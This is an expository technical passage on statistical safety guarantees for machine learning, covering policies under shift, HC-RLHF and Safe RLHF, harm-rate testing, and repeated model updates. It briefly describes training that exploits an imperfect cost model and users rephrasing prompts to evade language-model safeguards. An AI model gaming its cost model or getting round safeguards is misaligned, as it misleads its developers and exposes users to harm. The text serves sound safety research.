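The slope of this line is the gap between the groups. A smaller gap makes the overall rate more stable, but the rate could still be stable at a level the user doesn't want. The method therefore limits the rate's average squared distance from a chosen target over a range of proportions. It trains classifiers on differently weighted versions of the data and looks for an accurate mixture of them that meets the limit.

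Because the rate changes along a straight line, a limit on the average distance also limits the distance at each point:

distance from target at π ≤ c × (1 + |π − average π| / standard deviation of π)

The average and standard deviation are those of the proportions the method trains for. The number c is the square root of the allowed average squared distance, plus a margin for sampling error. If π is spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 and c is 1 percentage point, the overall rate stays within 2.7 points of the target for every π in that range. With high probability, this holds for all the proportions at once, so the user doesn't need to know which one will occur.

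In one experiment, Taturyan and colleagues trained on census data from California and tested on 11 other states. Their method's acceptance rate stayed closer to the target than the other methods' rates did, but it still varied because the states differ in more than their racial composition. The method also stayed closest to the target on Adult and on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants, but on Adult with demographic parity it lost more accuracy than the other methods when the fairness limit was strict.

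The standard fairness methods in this comparison limit the gap between groups and don't aim for a target rate, so it is unsurprising that they missed the target. A stable overall rate is useful to a university with a fixed number of places, but it is a separate requirement from protecting any particular group. A university that cares only about the gap would lose some accuracy without any benefit if it also required a stable rate.

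### Environments that drift

Some environments change a little all the time. Suppose an advertiser estimates from its records that a new policy's click rate would have fallen steadily from 4% to 3% over the past 50 weeks, while the old policy's rate stayed at 3.2%. The new policy's average is 3.5%, so with enough data an ordinary safety test would accept it. But if the trend continues, the new policy will do worse than the old one from next week.

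Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, extended the Seldonian approach to this problem. Their algorithm, SPIN, aims to ensure that a new policy is at least as good as the old one in a future episode, such as a later visit or day of treatment. The allowed failure probability is α. SPIN works as follows:

1. Split the past episodes into candidate data and held-out data.
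2. For any policy under consideration, use importance sampling to estimate how it would have performed in each past episode.
3. Fit a curve to these estimates over time and extend it to the future episode.
4. Using the candidate data, choose the policy whose forecast has the highest lower bound.
5. Using the held-out data, compute a lower bound on that policy's future performance and an upper bound on the old policy's, each with a failure probability of α/2.
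6. Switch to the new policy only if its lower bound is higher than the old policy's upper bound. Otherwise, keep the old policy.

Step 5 also needs a bound for the old policy, because a policy that has been safe so far may perform differently in the future. Both bounds come from the wild bootstrap, which repeatedly changes the signs or sizes of the errors around the fitted curve at random and refits the curve. The spread of the resulting forecasts is used to measure uncertainty. The bounds are approximate, so SPIN is quasi-Seldonian.

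No algorithm could give this guarantee if the environment might change in any way, because past data could not then be used to predict future performance. Chandak and colleagues show that assuming a limit on how much the environment's rules can change between episodes is usually too weak to help. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so that total performance lies between −100 and 100. If the probabilities of what happens after each action can shift by a total of 0.001 per episode, performance can change by up to 9.9 points per episode, so after about 20 episodes the limit no longer excludes any performance in that range.

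They instead assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve from a family the user has chosen, apart from independent random noise. The family might be straight lines, or combinations of waves for seasonal patterns. An ordinary safety test corresponds to a horizontal line. The assumption is plausible for a robot whose battery slowly wears out, but fails if the robot suffers sudden damage, gets new sensors or starts a different task.

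SPIN also assumes that the policy's own actions do not cause the drift. This excludes cases where people adapt to the system, such as visitors who gradually lose interest in the advertisements a policy shows them. Even when the assumptions hold, importance sampling can make the estimates so noisy that SPIN keeps the old policy.

### Setting a limit on the change

Each of these methods requires the user to specify a limit on how the future can differ from the past. For Shifty the limit is a range of group proportions, and for SPIN it is a family of curves. The user can't verify this limit from the training data, which contain only the old population. Statistical tests can show that a curve fits past performance badly, but a good fit doesn't prove that the curve will continue. Ten years of admissions records can show how much the share of state-school applicants usually varies, but they can't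 rule out a change in the law that doubles it.

Even before anyone knows the outcomes, the university can count the new applicants from each kind of school and compare their exam scores with those of earlier years. But it can't tell from these records alone whether more of the applicants will succeed or whether successful applicants now have different scores. Asiaee and Aryan's correction can estimate the new success rates only because it assumes that the scores of successful and unsuccessful applicants haven't changed.

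A user who can't choose a limit in advance can reverse the calculation and find the largest change at which the model would still pass. In the school example, the classifier passes if no more than about 60% of applicants come from state schools. The university can check that share every year and stop using the classifier if the share rises above 60%. A change in what grades mean is harder to catch in time, because the university won't see it until the new students have completed three semesters.

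## Training a language model to limit harmful responses

A language model is also a policy, since it responds to a prompt by choosing words partly at random. Testing a new version is in one way easier than testing a new policy for advertisements or insulin, because the new version can respond to stored prompts and a program can score its responses immediately. The developer therefore doesn't need importance sampling, but finding a score that measures harm is difficult.

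Chittepu and colleagues applied the Seldonian procedure to language models in June 2025. Their algorithm, HC-RLHF, adds a safety test to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training these models to follow people's preferences.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they will prefer by giving each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

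Pr(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a score 2 points higher gives 88%. The developer then trains the language model to increase its average reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the rewards can keep rising while the responses get worse.

A single score has to balance helpfulness against harm. If someone asks how to commit a crime, the most complete response is also the most harmful, while a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore had people judge the two qualities separately. The judgments of helpfulness trained a reward model, and the judgments of harm trained a cost model C, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. The language model's training then had this goal:

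maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ 0

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they constrained the average cost instead. Their method maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. It raises λ while the average cost is too high and lowers it once the average is low enough, so the user doesn't have to search for a suitable λ, the step that made penalties awkward in the hiring problem.

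The researchers put a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) through three rounds of Safe RLHF. Human reviewers judged 53% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. The final model was also more helpful. But Safe RLHF has no safety test, so nothing limits the probability that the finished model's average cost is above zero.

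### HC-RLHF step by step

HC-RLHF turns the limit on average cost into a Seldonian constraint:

g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] − τ

The average is over random prompts x and the responses y that model θ gives to them. The threshold τ is the highest acceptable average cost. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the prompts into D₁ and D₂.
2. Using D₁, train the model to maximise average reward, subject to: average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ.
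3. Let the trained model respond to the m prompts in D₂, score the responses with the cost model, and compute the t bound on g: U = c̄ − τ + (s / √m) × t.
4. If U is at most zero, return the model. Otherwise return NSF.

In step 3, c̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the m costs. Step 2 makes the constraint deliberately pessimistic, so that the model is likely to pass the test later. The size of the extra margin is

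K = 4 × t_B / √B + 2 × t_m / √m

where B is the number of responses in each training batch, and t_B and t_m are the t quantiles for samples of B and m. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. With δ = 0.1, 4,000 held-out prompts and batches of 128 responses, K is about 0.5. The model must then keep its average cost half a standard deviation below τ during training, while the safety test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. A model that meets the training target should pass easily.

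Penalising the standard deviation can have the side effect of discouraging unusually safe responses, because they also increase the spread. At K = 0.5, once a response is about two standard deviations safer than average, making it even safer lowers its score in training.

The proof is the same as for any Seldonian algorithm that tests a single candidate. It assumes that the average cost on D₂ is normally distributed, which is only approximately true, so HC-RLHF is quasi-Seldonian. The proof also requires that the prompts in D₂ were not used to train the language model or the cost model.

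Chittepu and colleagues describe a strict version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the costs to have a known range. A cost model's outputs don't naturally have one. A developer could instead count the responses with a cost above a cut-off and use the exact binomial bound.

The printed algorithm leaves τ out of the safety test. This makes no difference when τ is 0, but if τ were −12, a model with an average cost of −1 could pass the test even though −1 is greater than τ.

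### Experiments on three small models

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have 1.5 to about 3 billion parameters. The reward and cost models learned from human comparisons in *BeaverTails* (2023), a public data set with separate judgments of helpfulness and harm. The allowed failure probability δ was 0.1.

To measure the failure rate, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with τ set to 0, each time using 1,000 data points resampled from the same data. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none had an average cost above zero on a large separate set of prompts. If the trials had been independent, the true failure rate would be at most 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under the 10% allowed. Because they shared their data, the evidence is somewhat weaker. The experiment shows that the pessimistic training produced acceptable candidates,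 but it doesn't show that the safety test catches unacceptable ones, since there were none to reject.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B at five thresholds: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Each method had only one run per threshold, which Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge is too few to estimate a failure rate. Safe RLHF is also trained to meet the threshold with no margin, so it can easily end up slightly above. A lower target might have worked just as well in these runs, though without a guarantee.

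Chittepu and colleagues used their own reward and cost models and gpt-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, to judge the responses, rather than human judges. The table shows how gpt-4o-mini compared the two methods on 100 prompts.

| Model and quality judged | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
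| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

If the methods were equally good, helpfulness gaps as large as those observed would appear less than 1% of the time. For harmlessness, the figures are about 6% for Llama and 10% for Qwen, so the evidence that HC-RLHF reduces harm is weaker than the evidence that it improves helpfulness.

That is surprising, because a stricter limit on harm shouldn't by itself make responses more helpful. One possible explanation is that HC-RLHF used a different reinforcement-learning method from the original Safe RLHF. The comparison also covers only one trained model per method, and another training run might have given different results.

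### What sets the zero of the cost scale

HC-RLHF compares an average cost with a fixed threshold, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between costs. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the formula's predictions unchanged, but a model with an average cost of −3 would move to +2 and fail at τ = 0. Because people compare only responses to the same prompt, the shift could also differ between prompts. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), which uses the formula to rank harms, notes that such a scale has no absolute zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that scores of this kind need separate calibration before they can serve as a safety check.

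Safe RLHF deals with this by also asking people to label each response as harmful or harmless. Extra terms in the cost model's training push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. In effect, these terms compare each response with an imaginary one whose cost is zero, on the boundary between harmful and harmless.

Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out because they thought the terms artificially inflated and deflated costs. Nothing else in their training ties a cost of zero to the boundary between harmful and harmless responses. They still treat any response with a cost above zero as harmful, and they don't explain how they chose the thresholds from −4 to −12. The guarantee holds for whatever scale the cost model has, but a developer can't tell from it how many responses are harmful.

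A constraint relative to the starting model, like the one for insulin, would avoid the problem:

g(θ) = average of [C(x, new response) − C(x, old response)] − τ

Both responses are to the same prompt, so any shift in the scale cancels, even if the shift differs between prompts. With τ = 0, the constraint requires the new model to be no more harmful on average than the old one, according to the cost model.

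Labels may not fully solve the problem either. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, point out that five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a harmless response's score above zero. They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words, giving an unsafe score to a response that told a novelist to call a locksmith.

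They instead trained a cost model on labels alone, and it agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time. Dai and colleagues had also tried a classifier and found that training with it reduced harm much less than training with their cost model. A Seldonian test is valid whatever score guided the training, so a developer could use Dai and colleagues' cost model for training and a classifier's score for the test.

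Despite its title, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives no Seldonian guarantee. Pandit and colleagues prove that if the penalty for exceeding the limit is large enough, the best possible model nearly meets the limit on average cost. The theorem doesn't cover how likely training is to find such a model. In practice, they use a moderate penalty that they did not derive from the theorem.

### When training exploits the cost model

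Even when zero is set at the right point on its scale, the cost model can score responses wrongly. In Safe RLHF, the cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86% of test responses correctly, and it matched people's judgments of which of two responses was more harmful 70% of the time.

Training can make such errors more common. It rewards any response with a low cost, including harmful responses that the cost model wrongly rates as safe, so the finished model may produce many of them. This is the same problem as choosing by score, except that the errors come from the cost model rather than from chance in the data. The safety test can't detect the problem, even with held-out prompts, because it uses the same cost model. A larger test would only estimate a misleading average more precisely. To detect the problem, the developer needs a separate source of judgments, ideally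 people who read the finished model's responses.

The scale is also a poor measure of severity. A difference of 5 means that people would call one response more harmful than the other 99.3% of the time. People might agree equally strongly that an insult is worse than a polite reply and that instructions for an attack are worse than an insult. The two differences in cost would then be equal, even though the second difference in harm is larger.

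### Rare and severe responses

An average can hide a few very harmful responses. If 999 responses have a cost of −10 and one has a cost of +20, the average is −9.97, which meets even a threshold of −9.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrained the whole distribution of costs instead of limiting the average. Their method, RAD, sorts the new model's and the starting model's costs from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. Ideally, the new model has a lower cost at every rank. The developer can give the highest costs more weight, for example by counting only the worst few per cent of responses, whose average cost is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

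The tests of RAD used Qwen2.5-3B, with three training runs for each version. The cost model classified 97% of the CVaR version's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. The CVaR version's worst responses had lower costs than Safe RLHF's, but its average cost was higher. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, gpt-4o-mini rated the CVaR version better 29% of the time, Safe RLHF better 25% of the time, and the two as tied otherwise. These percentages varied by several points between runs, so the test doesn't show a clear difference.

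RAD's printed constraint also allows some responses to get worse. It adds up the improvements and requires the total to be large enough, but ignores any ranks at which the new model has a higher cost. A model could lower the cost of 99% of its responses by 12, raise the cost of the worst 1% by 100, and still meet the requirement of 10 used in the experiments. The researchers say such increases typically shrink towards zero during training. But RAD has no held-out safety test, so it doesn't limit the probability of returning a bad model.

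Training on only the worst responses is also inefficient, because a method that learns from the worst 1% has to generate 100 responses for each one it uses. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by sampling bad responses more often.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a guarantee about the worst responses as people rate them. Their method leaves the language model unchanged and filters what it produces:

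1. Generate several responses to each of a sample of prompts, and have people rate the harm in each one.
2. For each possible cut-off on a machine's harm score, keep the responses below the cut-off and record the worst human rating among them for each prompt.
3. Compute an upper bound on the CVaR of these ratings.
4. Choose the highest cut-off for which the bound stays within the user's limit, both there and at every lower cut-off.

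In use, the system generates several responses to each prompt and returns one that scores below the cut-off, or declines to respond if none does. With probability about 1 − δ over the sample of prompts, the CVaR of the human ratings stays within the limit. This holds no matter how poorly the machine score matches human opinion, although a poor match leads to more refusals. The guarantee is quasi-Seldonian because the standard version uses a normal approximation.

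This is closer to what a developer wants than a limit on the average cost, but it still doesn't control very rare harms. A harm that occurs once in a million responses makes up only one in 10,000 of the worst 1%, so it barely changes the CVaR.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

People can't read every response, so developers often use another language model as a judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to test a limit on the true rate of bad responses when the judge makes mistakes. Let TPR be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Then

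flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × harmful rate

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a limit of 2% on the harmful rate becomes a limit of 6.7% on the flagged rate. The developer estimates the TPR and FPR from a small set of responses that people have also labelled. To allow for errors in these estimates, the test uses a lower cut-off:

cut-off = L − z √(L(1 − L)/n + α² TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀)

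L is the limit on the flagged rate, α is the limit on the harmful rate, and n is the number of responses that only the judge has labelled. The human-labelled set contains n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless responses, and z is 1.645 for a failure probability of 5%.

The correction can make a judge less useful than no judge. Suppose people label 1,000 responses and find 12 harmful ones. Under the exact binomial bound, this is just enough to show that the harmful rate is below 2%. Now suppose the judge labels another 10,000 responses. The cut-off for the share it flags is 5.5%, but at a harmful rate of 1.2% it would flag about 6%, so the model would probably fail. The uncertainty about the judge's 5% false positive rate outweighs the benefit of the extra labels. The researchers derive the conditions under which a judge helps. Their main illustration uses a limit of 25%, far higher than any sensible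 limit for severe harms.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines the same two kinds of labels to estimate the failure rate. Either way, the rarer the harm, the more precisely the developer must know the judge's false positive rate.

### How many trials a rare harm requires

Suppose the developer wants to show that fewer than a share ε of responses are harmful, and the model passes only if n independent trials produce no harmful response. A model with a true rate of ε passes with probability

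(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

This is at most δ if n is at least ln(1/δ) / ε. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the test needs about 3/ε trials. The table also shows how many trials Hoeffding's inequality requires.

| Limit on the harmful rate | Trials needed with no failures | Same, with Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 150 million |
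| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |

Even if people had checked every response and found none harmful, the 4,000 prompts in HC-RLHF's safety test could therefore show only that the rate of harmful responses was below about 1 in 1,300.

Such a test is also difficult to pass. A model with a true failure rate of one in two million, half the limit in the last row, would complete 3 million trials without a failure only 22% of the time. If the developer allows one failure, the test needs about 4.7 million trials.

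At one minute per response, labelling 3 million responses would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A judge could reduce this if people checked only the responses it flagged. With a false positive rate of 1%, they would check about 30,000 responses. If the judge caught 90% of harmful responses, the test would need 3.3 million trials instead of 3 million. However, the developer would have to know how often the judge misses exactly this kind of harm, and there may be few examples to estimate that from.

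*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares these requirements with existing safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect result gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of harmful responses. The largest of the eight test sets it examines has 2,100 prompts and gives a limit of 0.14%. These tests can provide good evidence about harms that occur in 1% of responses, but very little about harms that occur in one in 10,000.

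The calculation also requires independent trials. Test designers often write many variations of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If each request has ten variations and their results have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction roughly halves the effective number of trials.

Published results often omit the information needed for such corrections. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic counted 4 problem cases among 328 prompts, but the model had responded to each prompt five times, so the harmful share of the 1,640 responses is unknown. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported rate of 0% doesn't show that there were no failures unless the developer also gives the number of trials and says how it rounded.

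### Prompts chosen to cause harm

The 3/ε rule applies to random prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to evade a model's safeguards, which their guarantee doesn't cover. One person can search for a prompt that evades them and share it with thousands of others, so a failure that was one in a million during testing can become common.

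Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with about 9,000 real user queries. The test prompts scored 0.18 with each other on a scale of similarity in wording, but only 0.06 with the real queries. Real attackers' prompts may be closer to the test prompts, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attackers' prompts to use for comparison.

Developers can also hire experts to attack a model. The experts adapt each attempt to the results of the last, so the attempts aren't independent, and Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial. If 59 independent campaigns all failed, the same calculation as before would show that a campaign of that kind succeeds less than 5% of the time. This is a useful guarantee against similar attackers, but it doesn't give the rate of harmful responses in ordinary use.

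### From small models to current ones

The largest models in the HC-RLHF experiments had about 3 billion parameters. The largest openly released models now have a trillion or more, and the leading companies don't publish the size of theirs. The safety test doesn't depend on the size of the model, because it uses only the responses and their scores. But larger models cost more to train and run, so a developer can't easily repeat the whole procedure 30 times to measure its failure rate. More capable models can also give harmful advice that neither a small cost model nor an ordinary reviewer would recognise.

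Rare failures matter more when a language model is widely used. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that language models in public use handle billions of queries a day. If one response in a million were harmful, a billion queries a day would produce about 1,000 harmful responses a day.

The method is meant to predict such failures from much smaller tests. It measures the probability that each test prompt will produce a harmful response, which may be tiny even if the model never gives one during the test. It then fits a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extends the curve to estimate the highest probability in a larger set of prompts. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value.

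These forecasts are useful warnings, but they depend on the curve continuing beyond the data. We can't assume this when proving a strict bound, because one prompt in a million might produce a harmful response every time and be missing from the test. A strict bound therefore still requires about 3/ε prompts, even if we measure probabilities instead of counting failures.

Chittepu and colleagues also tested only single responses. Many models now work as agents that use software tools to take long series of actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions per task and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, about one task in 1,000 will cause harm. A safety test for agents should therefore measure how often whole tasks cause harm, but tasks take longer to run and are harder to judge than written responses.

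## Testing a system that is updated again and again

A safety test for a language model covers only one version, and developers keep releasing new ones. Hospitals and banks also retrain their models as records accumulate. Each update may pass its own test at δ = 0.05, but the chance that at least one harmful model has passed grows with the number of updates.

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of k runs returns an unacceptable model is at most

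min(1, kδ)

With δ = 0.05, each run has at most a 5% chance of returning an unacceptable model. Adding these limits over 20 runs gives 100%, so the separate guarantees put no useful limit on the chance that at least one of the 20 runs returns an unacceptable model. The limit is lower if every run tests its candidate on fresh, independent data. Each run then has at most a 5% chance of error whatever happened before, so the chance of no error in 20 runs is at least 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the chance of at least one unacceptable model is at most about 64%.

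Retrying after NSF carries the same risk. Suppose every candidate a developer can produce is slightly over the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing. A developer who keeps trying will need 20 attempts on average before one passes, even if each test uses fresh data.

### When later candidates depend on earlier tests

If the developer fixes all 20 candidates in advance, they can test them all on one held-out data set and the kδ limit still holds. The insulin algorithm tested 27 candidates on the same records in this way. The limit fails when earlier test results influence later candidates.

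Suppose a classifier is allowed to be wrong on at most 5% of cases, and it fails the test because it is wrong on 60 of 1,000 held-out records. The developer adds a special rule for each of those 60 records. The new classifier makes no mistakes on the 1,000 records and passes, but the rules apply to almost no other cases, so its true error rate is still about 6%. The second test was almost certain to wrongly pass the classifier, whatever δ the developer chose.

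Reusing test data can give misleading results even if the developer never looks at the records. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) had a language model rewrite a prompt 100 times and kept each new version that scored higher on a fixed set of 60 questions. The final prompt's improvement on those questions was 4.6 percentage points larger than its improvement on a separate test set, even though the model had never seen the 60 questions. When it had seen them, the difference was 6.8 points. With 240 questions, the difference was about 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero.

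### Dividing δ over the runs

The simplest remedy is to choose a failure probability for the whole series of tests and divide it among them. Suppose a clinic accepts bad outcomes in at most 5% of cases, tests each update on 1,000 fresh cases with the exact binomial bound, and wants a total failure probability of 0.05.

| Tests planned | δ for each test | Most bad cases that would pass |
|---|---|---|
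| 1 | 0.05 | 38 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 34 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 31 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 28 |

A model with 30 bad cases would pass if the clinic had planned for 20 tests but not if it had planned for 100. A stricter threshold also rejects more good models. A model with a true rate of 3% passes about 94% of the time when the clinic plans one test, and about 62% of the time when it plans 20.

A clinic that doesn't know how many updates it will make can allot δ / (t(t + 1)) to test number t. If δ is 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the twentieth 0.00012, and the total never exceeds 0.05. Each update needs slightly more data to pass than the one before.

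### Bounds that hold at every sample size

A developer may also test the same model again as more data arrive. An ordinary bound is valid at a sample size chosen in advance. Recalculating it after every case and stopping at the first pass gives the model many chances to pass by luck. If the checking continued indefinitely, a model exactly at the limit would eventually pass.

A confidence sequence avoids this. It is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The betting test from the hiring problem can provide one. There, the gambler started with 1 unit, and the model passed if the final wealth was at least 20. If the true rate is 5% or more, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is also at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The clinic can therefore check after every case and accept the model as soon as the wealth reaches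 20. With a true rate of 3%, this typically takes about 600 cases instead of the original test's 1,000.

This guarantee applies to a single model, fixed before the data arrive. A retrained model requires a new bet that starts again from 1 unit, and a separate share of δ.

### Reusable held-out data

Collecting fresh test data for every update can be expensive. Hamm and Zhang prove that a developer can test many updates on one held-out set if the developer learns only whether each candidate passed.

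Until the first candidate passes, every answer is the same, so the sequence of candidates is as fixed as if the developer had written it down in advance. After that, the candidates may depend on which one passed. With T candidates and at most r acceptances, there are at most (T + 1)ʳ possible histories, and a union bound over all of them covers whichever one occurs. For a single score, measured for both the candidate and the current version, the margin is

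√((r ln(T + 1) + ln(4T/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of held-out cases. With 100 candidates, up to five acceptances and δ = 0.05, a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 6,400 cases. Fresh data for every candidate would take about 1,800 cases each time, or 180,000 in total.

The developer must not see the scores or the failed cases. Engineers usually study these to improve a model, so the developer needs a separate set of data for that. The counting argument comes from 2015 work by Dwork and colleagues, who also showed how to release scores safely by adding noise to them.

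### How small losses add up

Even when every test gives the right answer, a series of updates can do harm if each one is allowed to make things slightly worse. Hamm and Zhang study this in systems where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own prompt or instructions and an acceptance rule decides whether each new version goes into use. The system has several categories of task, such as solving equations or refusing harmful requests. Under TAME, a new version replaces the current one if it meets two conditions:

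- Its average score beats the current version's by at least a chosen margin.
- In every category, its score is no more than a chosen tolerance below a reference level, called the anchor.

The name stands for tolerance, anchor, margin and evaluation data. Many existing systems that check for losses use the previous version as the anchor. Hamm and Zhang compare that anchor with two others, the starting version and the best level each category has reached so far.

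One of their examples has two categories, a tolerance of 2 percentage points, and exact scores. Early updates raise the first category from 50% to 80%, while the second stays at 10%. Each of the next 25 proposals lowers the first category by 1.9 points and raises the second by 3.5.

| Anchor | Proposals accepted | First category at the end | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 25 | 32.5% | 65.0% |
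| Starting version | 16 | 49.6% | 57.8% |
| Best level so far | 1 | 78.1% | 45.8% |

Each version looks acceptable when compared with its predecessor, and the average keeps rising. But if the first category were refusing harmful requests, the system would end up refusing fewer than a third of them. Comparing every version with the starting version instead applies the tolerance once to the whole series, because the starting version never changes. Comparing with the best level reached so far also protects improvements, but it blocks nearly every later trade-off.

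Medical regulators face the same problem, known as bio-creep, when they approve successive changes to software. In simulations, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that bio-creep occurred regularly under policies with no limit on their error rate. Two policies with such a limit kept bio-creep under control and still approved most of the useful changes.

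A Seldonian constraint with zero tolerance is less exposed to this problem because it requires strong evidence that a new version is no worse than the old one. Losses can then add up only when tests give wrong results. But with a tolerance of 1 point, 20 updates could lose 20 points in total even if every test result were correct. Daedalus, the repeated version of the 2015 policy improvement method, avoided this because it kept the original policy's performance as the minimum.

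### TAME's guarantees and experiments

Real scores are estimates, which adds to the possible loss. Hamm and Zhang prove that with the starting version as the anchor, no category ever falls below its starting level by more than

tolerance + 2 × largest measurement error

Measurement error counts twice because the starting score may be measured too low and the new version's score too high. Suppose the tolerance is a drop of 2 points and each measurement can be off by 5. A category's starting score might be measured at 75% when it is really 80%, and the new version's score at 73% when it is really 68%. The new version passes because the measured loss is 2 points, although the true loss is 12.

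With high probability, this limit holds for every version in the series, however the proposals are made. By a second theorem, every accepted update truly improves the average if the margin is larger than the measurement error. Without a margin, two nearly equal versions can keep replacing each other as their measured scores vary.

Hamm and Zhang first tested the theorems in simulations with margins large enough for the guarantees to apply. None of the 608,743 accepted updates lowered the true average. No category broke the limit when the anchor was the starting version or the best level, but one category lost 50 points when the anchor was the previous version.

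These guarantees need a lot of data. With 100 test questions per category, the required margin was 19 points, and the rules accepted only one update across 18,000 runs of 300 proposals each. With moderate conflict between categories and 1,200 questions per category, comparing proposals with the starting version achieved 42% of the improvement possible with exact scores. With 20,000 questions per category, it achieved 86%. As in the hiring problem, the need for so much data comes largely from Hoeffding's inequality. The margin was 10 to 20 standard errors, and in a separate set of runs the rules still accepted no bad updates when the margin was halved.

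They then used a margin of two standard errors, which gives no strict guarantee, with 100 questions per category and strong conflict. When the anchor was the previous version, at least one category fell more than 20 points below where it started in 20% to 58% of runs, depending on the type of problem. With either of the other two anchors, this happened in less than 1% of runs. In the type of problem with the most losses, the share of runs with such a fall rose from 15% after 100 proposals to 58% after 300, as expected if small losses accumulate.

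When the anchor was the previous version, setting the tolerance to zero also protected the categories, with at most one such loss in 500 runs. But the systems then improved less than they did with the starting version as the anchor and a tolerance of 5 points.

The last experiments used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, to rewrite a prompt for six categories of mathematics question. Without a check on individual categories, one category's score fell by more than 20 points at some stage in 13 of 30 runs. In one run, a single update raised the average score from 39% to 61% but lowered the score for simple geometry from 29% to 8%. All 13 runs had recovered by the end, so testing only the final prompt would not have revealed these losses.

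No category fell that far in 30 runs that used the starting version or the best level as the anchor. None fell that far in 15 runs that used the previous version either, because those runs accepted only about four updates each, too few for small losses to build up. The language-model experiment therefore supports checking each category, but the support for comparing with the starting version comes from the proof and the simulations.

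TAME protects only the categories that someone measures, and Hamm and Zhang point out that it can also fail to detect the loss of a safeguard. If two instructions prevent the same failure, an update can delete one without changing any score. The system then has no backup if the other instruction later stops working.

### Staying close to a safe policy

TAME accepts or rejects a new version as a whole. Conformal policy control, the method by Prinster and colleagues, can instead use part of a new policy's behaviour. It needs an older policy whose expected loss is known to be within the user's limit α, and limits how much more often the new policy may choose any action:

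controlled probability ∝ min(new probability, β × safe probability)

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to sum to 1. A small cap β returns the safe policy, and a large one leaves the new policy unchanged.

Suppose the safe policy chooses action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, while the new policy chooses A 20% of the time and B 80%. Action A causes harm in 1% of cases and B in 7%.

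| Cap β | Share of action B | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 67% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 80% | 5.8% |

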